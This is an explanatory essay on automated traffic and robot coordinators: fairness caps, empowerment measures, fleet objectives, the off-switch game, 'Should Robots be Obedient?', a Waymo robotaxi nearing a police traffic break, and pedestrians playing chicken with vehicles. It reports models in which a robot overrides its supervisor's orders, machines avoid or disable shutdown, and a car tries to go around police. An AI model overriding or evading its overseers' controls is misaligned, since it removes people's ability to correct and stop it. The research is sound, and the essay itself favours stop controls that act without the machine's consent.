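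In a network with two roads, one always takes 60 minutes, and the other takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. Total travel time is lowest when half the drivers take each road. Half then spend 60 minutes and half spend 30, for an average of 45. If a cap of K = 1.5 limits the slower trip to 1.5 times the faster one, two thirds of drivers use the second road, which then takes 40 minutes. The average rises to 46 minutes and 40 seconds, 1 minute and 40 seconds longer than without the cap.

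Simulations suggest that caps can add little to total travel time. Using data from six real networks, including Anaheim and three districts of Berlin, Jalota and colleagues could halve the ratio between the slowest and fastest trips while adding at most 2 percent to the total. But central routing could save little time on those networks in the first place, so a cap could not add much. It might add more in a city where selfish route choice lengthens trips more.

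The effect of a cap also depends on what it measures. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) reviews many earlier methods that allow only routes within a fixed percentage of the shortest one. This rule is easy to explain to drivers, but a short route can be badly congested, and Jalota and colleagues point out that actual travel times may then differ by much more than that percentage.

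The main weakness of a hard constraint is that a single case can dominate it. Su, Alanqary and colleagues (2026) call worst-case measures brittle for this reason in *Average Unfairness in Routing Games*. They propose dividing the average travel time by the fastest travel time instead. They prove that the best plan under a limit on this ratio has a total travel time no higher than that of any plan under the same limit on the worst case, and strictly lower on networks of parallel roads.

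But the average does little to protect individuals. Suppose the drivers in the ramp example normally take 20 minutes. Holding one of them for another 30 makes her trip 2.5 times as long as the others, but raises average unfairness only from 1 to 1.00015. A limit of 1.1 would let the coordinator hold 666 drivers out of 10,000 for half an hour each. The average is a good measure of how a network treats people overall, but a separate cap on accumulated delay should protect each person. Below that cap, adding up everyone's time is reasonable.

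### Measuring the options people have left

Delay captures only part of what people lose when a system makes their decisions. A driver may arrive on time and still have had no say in where she went. Empowerment measures how much a person's actions affect what happens next. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed building assistants that increase it, so that they can help people without having to guess their goals. One common formula is

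E = I(the person's next H actions; the state after H steps)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the actions reveals about the outcome. If a driver at a junction is equally likely to take any of four exits, and her choice determines where she ends up, her empowerment is 2 bits. If the coordinator sends her to the same exit whatever she does, it is zero.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, base their version on the goals a person can actually reach:

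power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

Here C(g) is the probability that the person attains goal g, discounted for delay, and the sum covers all the goals she might have. The probability comes from a model of human behavior, so it can include mistakes. For example, ignoring delay, a driver with four possible goals, one of which is to stay where she is, has 2 bits of power if she can reach all four for certain. Closing the road to one destination reduces this to 1.58 bits. If all the roads stay open but she reaches each of the three destinations only half the time, she has 0.81 bits. By this measure, unreliable access to all three destinations can be worse than losing one completely.

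Under the same formula, a system can offer a person too many options, because past a certain number her extra mistakes outweigh the extra choice. For a noisily rational person who gains 1 unit of value from reaching her goal, the ideal number is about two at β = 1. At β = 0.5 her choices are less random, and the ideal number rises to about six. In the paper's inverse notation, these values of β are 1 and 2.

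To combine the power of many people, Heitzig and Potham use

total power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × individual power)

The parameter ξ sets how heavily the total weights people with little power. No gain to k others who each start with 1 bit of choice can make up for taking away one person's last bit, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. This protects the person against gains to seven others when ξ = 3, and against gains to 10,000 when ξ is about 13.3. The rule is a compromise between a cap and an ordinary sum, because a large enough group can still outweigh one person, but designers decide how large that group must be when they choose ξ.

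Empowerment is hard to compute as an objective, and Du and colleagues used a simpler substitute for their real-time tests. Having more options can also conflict with what people want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and so has fewer choices of vacation. An assistant that maximized the family's options might hinder that decision.

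In Heitzig and Potham's toy models, the system would usually let people pause it, but for most settings it would disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. That is unacceptable for infrastructure, where operators must be able to shut a coordinator down permanently. Their proposal is still theoretical, and they call for independent attempts to break it.

The main weakness in shared spaces is that helping one person can take options away from another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in small simulated grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes to help the user. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, one trained to increase the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 56 percent of layouts, depending on what it was able to do, and one trained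 to infer the user's goal did so in 49 to 96 percent.

The goal-inferring assistant's 96 percent rate came from a version in which it could freeze the bystander for three time steps, which it did repeatedly when the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment assistant expected the bystander to move at random and had less reason to stop it, which may explain why its rate was 27 percent in the same setting.

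Adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective increased that empowerment in 52 percent of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly, however. We can't infer much about a city from these percentages, since each grid had only 25 squares. But a coordinator that counts the options of registered drivers and leaves out those of pedestrians could easily disempower pedestrians in the same way.

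### The price of anarchy

The efficiency lost by letting people choose their own routes depends on the network. The price of anarchy is the total travel time when everyone chooses selfishly, divided by the lowest total possible. On the two-road network above, selfish drivers all choose the second road because it is never slower than the first. Everyone then spends 60 minutes, while the best plan averages 45, so the price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3.

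That is also the worst case for roads whose delay grows in a straight line with traffic, according to *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025). In a much milder example from the same textbook, thirty cars choose between a road that takes 50 minutes and one that takes 45 minutes plus a minute for each car on it. Selfish drivers all spend 50 minutes, and the best possible plan would save them an average of 12.5 seconds. Overruling drivers for that would be hard to justify. Gains can be much larger elsewhere. *A Cooperative Compliance Control Framework for Socially Optimal Mixed Traffic Routing* (2025) reports a simulation in which a planner steered selfish drivers toward better routes and cut the average trip from 1,342.9 to 1,029.1 seconds, or by 23.3 percent.

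A coordinator that routes only part of the traffic can capture some of the gain. Kolarich and Mehr (2022), in *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks*, study a public planner that routes a share f of the cars for everyone's benefit while the remaining drivers choose selfishly. One simple strategy takes the best overall plan and sends a fraction f of its traffic along each road. With straight-line delays and cars that all take up equal road space, earlier work had shown that

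price of anarchy ≤ (1 + √(1 − f))² / (2(1 + √(1 − f)) − 1)

The limit is 1.33 when the planner routes no cars. It falls to 1.27 when the planner routes a quarter of them, 1.21 at half and 1.13 at three quarters, and reaches 1 only when the planner routes every car. The early gains are modest, at least in the worst case.

Automated cars that choose routes selfishly may increase the price of anarchy. They can follow each other closely, so they add less delay than human-driven cars. If μ is the delay from an automated car as a fraction of the delay from a human-driven one, the price of anarchy with selfish routing is at most 4μ/(4μ − 1), for μ above 1/4. This limit rises from 1.33 at μ = 1 to 2 at μ = 0.5. Part of the increase comes from the best possible plan getting faster, so a higher ratio does not necessarily mean slower traffic. Still, Kolarich and Mehr cite earlier results in which the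 added road capacity made congestion worse.

A company that coordinates a fleet of cars would probably minimize its own customers' average travel time instead of everyone's. Toso, Parise and colleagues (2024), in *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency*, found that such a fleet may have no effect until it reaches a critical size, about 25 percent of traffic in their example. When a small fleet moves cars off a busy road, human drivers fill the space, and total traffic on each road stays the same. Under fairly mild conditions, a larger fleet never increases the price of anarchy on parallel roads, but it can on networks with several origins and destinations.

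Coordinating traffic can shorten the average trip while making some drivers' trips longer. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (2025) gives an example with two roads, expressed here in minutes. Road A takes 10 minutes plus 20 times the share of cars using it, and road B takes 20 minutes plus 10 times its share. If each driver picks the faster road, every trip takes 23.3 minutes. The plan with the lowest average sends half the cars down each road, so trips take 20 minutes on A and 25 on B, an average of 22.5.

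If part of this traffic is a fleet that minimizes its own average travel time, the fleet's critical size works out to 50 percent. At 75 percent, its passengers average 23.1 minutes and the remaining human drivers average 21.7. The fleet shortens its own trips slightly and everyone else's much more, so its passengers have a reason to leave and drive themselves.

The same problem exists when the fleet carries everyone and follows the best plan. Even if it rotates routes so that each passenger averages 22.5 minutes, a passenger who leaves the fleet to drive can take road A in 20. According to the paper, passengers will stay only if a minute of riding bothers them less than 8/9 as much as a minute of driving, which is unlikely to be true of everyone. So a coordinator that depends on willing customers may be unable to keep using the most efficient plan.

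### Fleet objectives and who pays for them

*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulates automated cars learning to pursue different objectives. The simulation used the road network of Csömör, a Hungarian town, where 1,200 drivers each chose among three routes every day. The human drivers followed a form of noisy rationality and updated their expected travel times from experience. After 1,000 simulated days, automated cars replaced 377 of them. These cars trained for 3,000 days while the remaining humans did no learning, and then both groups adapted to each other for another 2,000 days.

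Each automated car's objective was to minimize a weighted sum of four travel times: its own, its group's average, the human drivers' average and everyone's average. A selfish car put all the weight on its own time, an altruistic car put it all on everyone's average, and a social car split it equally between the two. The table shows the percentage of travel time saved compared with the period before automation, so a negative number means trips took longer.

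| Objective | Automated cars | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 4.57 | −0.70 | 0.96 |
| Social: own time and everyone's | 4.21 | −0.66 | 0.87 |
| Collaborative: own time and the fleet's | 4.28 | −0.71 | 0.86 |
| Competitive: own time, and delay for humans | 4.59 | −0.75 | 0.93 |
| Altruistic: everyone's time | −23.06 | 0.27 | −7.06 |
| Malicious: delay for humans | −36.29 | −5.43 | −15.12 |

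In the first four cases, travel times improved by more than 4 percent for the automated cars and worsened by about 0.7 percent for human drivers. The automated cars took the best routes, and some human drivers moved to worse ones. The total improved, so a planner who judges by a weighted sum of travel times would approve. The human drivers might reasonably object, since more than 800 of them lost a little time on average so that 377 automated cars could save more. The losses were also uneven, with travel times rising for some trips and staying the same or falling for others.

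The social objective was barely better for human drivers than the selfish one. A single car's choice affects its own travel time much more than the average for everyone, so its own time probably dominated what it learned. This weak influence on the average may also explain why altruistic cars made traffic worse. Every car learned separately, without communication or central control, and Akman and colleagues suggest that altruism was hard to learn in this setting. The result is therefore weak evidence against central routing for the public good, but it shows that a well-meant objective can fail badly in practice. Each case ran only three times, which is too few to take the small differences among the first four objectives seriously.

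Self-interest can also benefit both automated cars and human drivers. Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, trained automated cars to change lanes purely to increase their own speed. In a range of simulations, both these cars and the human-driven ones were better off than in fully mixed traffic. The automated cars tended to group together, which let them follow each other closely and freed road space. For example, if automated cars need 35 percent of the road to match the speed of mixed traffic and human drivers need 55 percent, the remaining 10 percent lets both go faster. When the two groups together need more than the whole road, in the underlying theory they travel mixed at a single speed.

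## When to follow a human instruction and when to depart from it

People will sometimes order a coordinator to do something that its objective ranks low, even when designers have chosen that objective well. For example, a shift lead might send the robots the long way around, or a police officer might hold a car at a green light. The order may be a mistake, or it may be the best evidence the coordinator will get of what people want. Two theoretical papers from the University of California, Berkeley, show when a machine does better by obeying. Both assume one person and one machine, which makes the reasoning easier to follow but is a serious limitation for shared infrastructure.

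### The supervision model

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot working under a supervisor. At each step the supervisor orders an action, and the robot chooses whether to take that action or another. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as how long a route takes and how close it passes to people. The supervisor knows the weights, and the robot must infer them from her orders. The two share a goal, so the robot gains by disobeying only if its choice is better for her. She is noisily rational, so some of her orders are mistakes. Most of the results assume that each situation is independent of the one before.

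Obedience is the probability that the robot does what the supervisor ordered. The autonomy advantage is the extra value the robot can expect to gain by using its own judgment:

autonomy advantage = expected value of the robot's action − expected value of the ordered action

A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1. Its autonomy advantage is zero because it does exactly as well as the person in charge, so a robot can only have a positive advantage if it sometimes disobeys.

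Suppose a shift lead can send robots down a short aisle or a long one. If she cares most about speed, the short aisle is worth 2 to her and the long one 0. If she cares most about keeping robots away from the packing stations, the values are reversed. The coordinator starts with even odds between these two possibilities and assumes β = 1, so it expects her to order the aisle she prefers 88 percent of the time. Each order for the short aisle multiplies the odds that she cares most about speed by 7.39, and each order for the long aisle divides them by 7.39. After three orders for the short aisle, the odds are about 403 to 1. If she then orders the long aisle, they fall to about 55 to 1, and the coordinator still expects the short aisle to be worth 1.96 to her and the long one 0.04. It therefore disobeys her fourth order and sends the robots down the short aisle.

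### Why only a perfect supervisor gets full obedience

The best possible robot in this model considers every set of weights the supervisor might have, treats those that fit her past orders as more likely, and takes the action with the highest average value. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot always obeys if and only if the supervisor is perfectly rational.

The proof has two cases. A perfectly rational supervisor orders only the best action, so each order rules out every set of weights that would have made another action better. Her latest order is therefore best under every remaining set, and also under their average, so the robot obeys. If the supervisor makes mistakes, the robot still learns from her orders, and its estimate of her weights approaches the true weights, provided the robot did not rule those out at the start. Eventually the estimate is accurate enough for the robot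 to recognize a bad order and decline to follow it.

In the long run, then, the robot follows only the orders that are optimal anyway. That is ideal if its model is correct. But it also means the robot treats an order only as evidence about what the supervisor wants, not as a reason to act in itself.

The paper's simulations used 10 actions, 10 features and β = 2, with random weights and features. The simulated robot used maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the past orders most probable and ignores any earlier assumptions. Its autonomy advantage rose to the maximum possible while its obedience fell. The eventual advantage was larger with more erratic supervisors, but the robot took longer to reach it.

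With the two aisles, for example, the shift lead orders the wrong aisle 12 percent of the time at β = 1 and loses 2 each time, so a coordinator that knew her preference would gain an average of 0.24 per order. At β = 4 she is wrong 38 percent of the time, and the gain would be 0.76. But at β = 4 each order changes the coordinator's odds on which aisle she prefers by a factor of only 1.65, so it needs an average of about 41 orders to become 99 percent sure, compared with about 4 at β = 1.

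A coordinator might get 41 orders from a shift lead in a week, but it will probably get only one from a police officer or a stranded driver. One order is usually too little evidence to tell whether someone is erratic, so the coordinator mostly can't benefit from disobeying erratic people when they are strangers.

### When the model is wrong

Suppose the shift lead ordered the robots to take the long aisle because she had smelled detergent in the short one. If the coordinator's model has no feature for wet floors, the coordinator treats her order as a mistake and sends the robots into the spill.

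Milli and colleagues tested this kind of error by leaving features out of the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed more than it should have, and its autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning the supervisor would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features instead, the robot was more obedient than with the correct model and still eventually reached the maximum advantage.

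The difference arises because a robot of this type never follows an order that would not be best under any set of weights. For example, if length is the only feature in its model, the robot always treats an order to take the middle-length route of three as a mistake, because someone who likes short routes would order the shortest and someone who likes long ones would order the longest. With more features, the robot has more ways to explain an order.

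A wrong value of β does less damage if the robot uses maximum likelihood, because changing β only rescales the estimated weights and doesn't change which action the robot chooses. The error affects the theoretically best robot more because that robot also relies on its earlier assumptions. Suppose it starts 90 percent sure that the shift lead cares about speed, and her first order is for the long aisle. If it assumes β = 1, it is still 55 percent sure that she cares about speed, and it disobeys. If it assumes β = 0.5, it obeys. The maximum-likelihood robot obeys in both cases, and Milli and colleagues prove that it follows a supervisor's first order whenever any other robot of this type would.

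They use this result to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and for each one it works out whether it would have obeyed if that had been its first order. With a correct model, it should nearly always have obeyed. If it often would not have, the model is probably missing something, so the robot keeps obeying permanently. In simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as well when they were not.

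However, the check would not have caught the spill. An order for the long aisle would not look wrong, because it makes sense on its own as a preference for keeping away from the packing stations. Ten orders given on a dry floor also contain no information about orders given on a wet one.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now, mainly because a model of human preferences will almost certainly be incomplete. An obedient robot's losses are limited to its supervisor's mistakes, while a disobedient robot with a poor model adds mistakes of its own.

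One objection to obedience is that a supervisor's mistakes can do great harm. The paper itself says that a car should not let a child accidentally switch on manual driving. Its simulations use abstract numbers, so they can't show how often real operators are wrong or how much harm their mistakes do. The case for obeying trained operators, who know the site, still seems strong. It is weaker when an order endangers a third person, because the supervisor's mistake would then harm someone else.

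### The off-switch game

The supervision model leaves out the option of asking before acting. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a robot that has this option. The robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch the robot off. Switching off has a value of zero, and the robot is unsure whether the action's value is positive or negative.

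Suppose a coordinator deciding whether to reopen an aisle estimates a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 10 percent chance of losing 40. Acting at once is worth 5 on average. If the coordinator waits for a shift lead who always judges correctly, it reopens the aisle only in the good case, which is worth 9 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

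The robot benefits from waiting for the person's decision only if that decision carries information. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot could never gain by waiting.

Human error weakens the coordinator's reason to defer, and so does its own confidence. If the shift lead is equally likely to misjudge a good reopening and a bad one, waiting for her decision is better than acting at once as long as she is wrong less than 31 percent of the time. If the coordinator is 99 percent sure that reopening is safe, that limit drops to 4 percent. An overconfident coordinator would therefore bypass a shift lead who is wrong only 5 percent of the time.

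For a noisily rational person, and a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the paper derives

incentive to wait = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × probability of correction

Responsiveness is how much the chance that the person allows an action rises, on average, with each extra unit of the action's value. A correction is a decision against the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person's judgment, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person's corrections were unrelated to the action's merits. In the paper's example, a car is driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor, so it would be irresponsible to offer them an off switch.

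Designers could make a machine more deferential by programming it to be less certain than the evidence warrants, but this would also make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more available actions. A coordinator with thousands of possible routes would become much less useful if designers made it deferential in this way.

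Later work supports the link between uncertainty and deference but finds more cases in which it fails. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is boundedly rational, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if the machine is uncertain. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the machine can have information that the person lacks. Even when the person is perfectly rational, the best joint strategy sometimes has the machine avoid shutdown. Limited communication between them can make the machine defer less.

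That result is worrying for infrastructure, because a coordinator usually has far more data than the engineer watching it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the person is the only source of information in their game, and that a robot with other sources might have a reason to disable its off switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. So an operator's stop control should work without the coordinator's agreement. A well-calibrated estimate of uncertainty helps the coordinator decide when to ask, but it is too weak to be the only safeguard for the off switch.

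### Orders that conflict

Neither paper covers a coordinator that serves many people, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave even the two-person case to future work. Suppose two shift leads share a floor. One always orders the short aisle and the other always orders the long one, each for good reasons. A coordinator that treats all these orders as coming from one supervisor would mistake the leads' disagreement for one incompetent person picking aisles at random, and would conclude that the orders contain little information.

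Modeling each person separately corrects the mistake, but their orders can still conflict. If two people's orders conflict half the time, the coordinator can follow at most 75 percent of them. The theorem about perfectly rational supervisors therefore no longer holds, because even if both shift leads were perfectly rational, the coordinator would have to disobey one of them when their orders conflicted.

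A deeper problem with the off-switch argument is that a coordinator that maximizes total benefit can do better by ignoring a person's veto, even if she never misjudges her own interests. Suppose a driver can veto a detour that is equally likely to benefit her by 1 or harm her by 1, and that benefits everyone else by a total of 5. She vetoes it exactly when it would harm her. Sending her on the detour without asking produces an average total benefit of 5. Letting her decide produces only 3, because half the time she refuses and everyone else loses the benefit of 5.

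The original theorem requires the person at the switch to care about everything included in the machine's objective. A grid engineer responsible for the whole network roughly meets this condition, but a driver deciding about her own trip does not. The information argument for deference is therefore much stronger for operators than for independent users. A driver's right to refuse a detour has to be based on her claim to run her own affairs. Designers should protect that right with a rule, because the coordinator's estimate of total value may well favor overriding her.

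Once people know that their instructions affect a shared plan, they have a reason to exaggerate. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that impossibility theorems about voting apply to a machine that acts for several people with different preferences. According to one of these, Gibbard's theorem, any non-random method of choosing among three or more outcomes either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes lets someone gain by acting strategically. For instance, if a coordinator gives priority to drivers who mark their trips as urgent, many drivers will mark ordinary trips as urgent.

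People have less reason to mislead a machine when doing so leaves them worse off. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up to a paper with the same main title, analyzes a game in which people first choose among options for themselves and the machine then acts to maximize everyone's total reward. To mislead the machine, a person has to pick a worse option. The paper shows that people's choices reveal their preferences straightforwardly if they earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own actions. By this reasoning, the tolls a driver pays are better evidence of how she values her time than the requests she makes in an app. This helps little with operators, who usually lose nothing personally by the orders they give.

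### A robotaxi at a police traffic break

In November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers, who were neither operators nor users of the system, set up a traffic break while clearing debris from Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars create a traffic break by turning on their lights and weaving slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. No sign or signal tells drivers to stay back, so they work it out from the officers' behavior.

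On November 6, a driverless Waymo robotaxi reached the line of stopped traffic and searched for a route around it. The car edged toward an opening near the patrol cars and paused, and an officer then swerved into the gap (Potter, *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*). It also drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It eventually returned to the line. The highway patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

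The day before, three Waymo cars had entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the department cited both incidents but named repeated entry into construction zones as the "imminent hazard". Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. Rivers counts eight closed-lane incidents from October 1 to November 6 and three more on November 9, none with a collision or injury. At the end of November, the company was still working on a fix.

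The car may have failed to recognize the order rather than disobeyed it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a July filing with the federal road-safety regulator, Waymo gave two causes for earlier entries into freeway work zones. The cars failed to recognize the zone, or they wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards. The public accounts of the traffic break do not establish whether either cause applied there. Making a car more deferential helps only if it has recognized the instruction. A car that mistakes the patrol vehicles for slow traffic needs better perception, or in Milli and colleagues' terms, a feature missing from its model.

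There is a case for letting the car use its own judgment. Waymo reports that its cars have 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, and Hogan doubts the outcome would have been too bad if the car had got through. But the officers probably knew more about the debris than the car did, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a machine missing one key fact can choose an action that a person knows would be disastrous.

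A closure is also useful because everyone obeys it. Workers walk into a closed lane assuming it will stay empty, so a car that enters it is dangerous even if its estimate of the risk is usually right. Both theoretical models leave out this reliance on other people's obedience. On a road, it probably matters more than any gain from the car's judgment.

### Whose instruction counts

The officers' authority came from the law and covered everyone on that stretch of road, whoever owned the cars. A coordinator cannot infer from a single gesture whether the person making it is entitled to do so, and when equally rational people give conflicting orders, it has no basis for deciding who is in charge. Designers should therefore record who may decide what, and within which limits, before any conflict arises. For example, a passenger can choose the destination but cannot cancel an officer's road closure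 to get there.

AI systems also need a rule for when an instruction ends. Both models treat an order as applying to a single step, but an officer's signal may have to last until she withdraws it. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one of Waymo's November recalls followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view. An earlier filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that stopped for a school bus and set off again before its lights had stopped flashing or its stop arm had folded back. A car that loses sight of the person directing it should assume that the last instruction still holds if it was to stop, but not if it was to go, because the officer may have changed it while out of view.

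Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. Stopping for a stranger usually causes a short delay, whereas driving through a red light on a stranger's word could kill someone. So a car can reasonably obey almost anyone who signals it to stop, if stopping is safe, and demand much better evidence of authority before it does something dangerous.

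Electronic instructions make it easier to check who sent them. Under California's 2026 rules, emergency officials can send a request directing a company's fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes (California Insider, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). But a car going 65 miles per hour covers more than two miles in that time, so it still has to understand directions from officers in front of it. Police can also cite the company for a moving violation even if nobody is in the car (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*).

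Sometimes two legitimate instructions conflict. Hogan gives the example of an officer whose detour leads onto a highway that the robotaxi isn't allowed to use. The officer knows why the road ahead is closed but may not know about the ban, and the regulator that imposed the ban could not have foreseen the closure. The car can follow both instructions by staying off the closed road and the highway. It should pull over somewhere safe and connect the officer to a remote operator, who can explain the restriction and agree on another route.

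## Yielding to people, and what happens when they take advantage of it

Most people who get in a machine's way step or drive into its path without giving it any instruction, and expect it to stop. It nearly always should, but a machine that yields to everyone can end up not moving at all, and people who notice that it always yields have a reason to cut in front of it more often.

### The freezing robot problem

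*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem. When a robot is moving through a busy crowd and the situation becomes too complex, its planner rates every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless maneuvers. According to *Frozone* (2020), some robots instead swing back and forth, which can end in a collision.

Trautman and Krause found that forecasts and their uncertainty have little to do with why robots freeze in crowds. Uncertainty does grow quickly. In a crowd of one person per square meter, where anyone might move at 2 meters per second, the circles that people could reach add up to the area of the whole floor after 0.28 seconds. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an uncertainty explosion. But a robot can freeze even when its forecast is certain. Suppose two people walk side by side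 down a corridor, 60 centimeters apart, toward a robot that needs 80. If the robot's planner predicts with certainty that they will keep straight on, it finds no way through. In reality each of them would probably move over by 15 centimeters once the robot headed for the gap. The planner doesn't account for this because it predicts people's paths as if the robot weren't there.

Their solution, called interacting Gaussian processes, predicts everyone's path together, including the robot's. It starts with a range of likely paths for each person and the robot, then lowers the probability of any combination in which two of them come too close. The robot follows its own path in the most probable combination. In the corridor, that is the one where both people shift slightly and the robot goes between them.

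Trautman, Ma and colleagues later completed 488 runs for *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. At about one person per square meter, a robot whose planner included a cooperation model did about as well as a remote human operator. A planner without the cooperation model behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a simpler planner that only reacted to its surroundings failed above 0.55 people per square meter.

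Expecting people to cooperate made the robot safer, but that expectation is wrong when someone is reading a phone or has decided not to move. *Frozone* tries to reduce freezing without assuming cooperation, though only in crowds of up to about one person per square meter. A robot that counts on people to make room should approach slowly enough to stop if they don't.

### Chicken with a car that always yields

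In the game of chicken, two drivers race toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A pedestrian and a car that reach a crossing at the same moment play much the same game. In this version, each cell lists the seconds lost by the pedestrian, then by the car, and a collision counts as a loss of 100 seconds.

| | Car goes | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | 100, 100 | 0, 5 |
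| Pedestrian yields | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

If the car goes with probability q, the pedestrian loses 100q seconds on average by stepping out and 5 seconds by waiting. She should therefore step out whenever q is below 5 percent, the loss from waiting divided by the loss from a collision. If the car always yields, q is zero, so she always steps out and the car always loses 5 seconds.

If she starts with no idea how often cars yield, seeing 19 yield in a row brings her estimate of q below 5 percent. But if she counts a collision as a loss of a million seconds, which is more realistic, the threshold is 5 in a million. She would then have to see about 200,000 cars yield in a row, so experience alone is too slow. Learning the rule is much faster, because once she believes that the software stops for anyone in front of it, she needs no more evidence.

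Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, analyze a similar game in which a cyclist can tell automated cars from human-driven ones. The automated car's best choice is to stop, whatever the cyclist does. In the equilibrium where people randomize, the cyclist yields to a human driver about 94 percent of the time and never yields to an automated car. Michieli and Badia chose the payoffs by hand, so the 94 percent means little, but the contrast does not depend on the exact values. In their simulations, collisions became rarer as the share of automated cars rose. Refusing to yield is safe for the cyclist when the car really does stop, but it causes delay.

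That delay grows much faster than the number of pedestrians. If λ pedestrians per second arrive at random, all of them claim priority, and the car needs a gap of T seconds, then

average wait = (e^(λT) − λT − 1)/λ

If a car needs a 5-second gap between pedestrians to go, it waits 1.5 seconds on average when one arrives every 10 seconds, 17 seconds when one arrives every 2 seconds, and more than two minutes when one arrives every second. A car that always yields can therefore work well on most streets but get stuck outside a stadium.

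### A real vehicle that sometimes doesn't yield

Sequential Chicken models an encounter between a pedestrian and a car as many small decisions. The two approach each other along a row of squares, and on each turn both choose to move one square or two. Working backward from the end gives the best probability of slowing down at each distance. This probability rises as they get closer, so one of them has almost always given way before they meet. There is always a small chance that neither gives way, and without that chance neither would have a reason to do so.

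In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) ran what they describe as the first test of this approach with a real automated vehicle and human subjects. They asked 27 volunteers to cross in front of a small one-person vehicle 20 times each. The vehicle looked for a pedestrian on course to meet it and drew its next move from the model every half second, either keeping its speed or halving it. It never steered around anyone. After each crossing, the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer if the pedestrian had won and farther away if she had lost, so that the two kept arriving at nearly the same time.

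Safety rules limited the vehicle to 0.2 meters per second and required volunteers to put a foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of their normal pace. The researchers had to hide pedestrians from the software that normally prevents collisions, because the vehicle could not have played the game otherwise. Instead, a person on board held down a switch and could cut the power by letting go, and the vehicle hit nobody.

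Of 5,773 recorded moments, 572 involved a real conflict, and the pedestrian won 57 percent of these. Between 4 meters and 1 meter from the meeting point, people slowed down about as often as the model predicted. Within 1 meter, the model predicted that people would yield half the time, but nearly all of them yielded. Few people got that close without yielding earlier, so the error matters little in practice. Soni and Fox did not compare the model with any other model.

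The model fitted best when it equated a crash with a delay of only 3 seconds for the pedestrian, although the researchers would expect people in real traffic to act as if it were equivalent to millions of seconds. The vehicle's own choices were based on a value of 100 seconds. A collision at that speed would hardly have hurt, and the volunteers knew that someone could stop the vehicle. The model also counts a near miss as a crash, so people may have been avoiding the discomfort of having a vehicle so close. All three explanations are plausible, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

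The three volunteers involved in the emergency stops all said afterward that they had been testing the person with the switch and would have been less aggressive without the switch. Knowing about it changed how they behaved, as the simple game predicts. However, the experiment did not include a vehicle that always yields, so we can't tell how much time the assertive one saved.

### Bullying on a one-lane bridge

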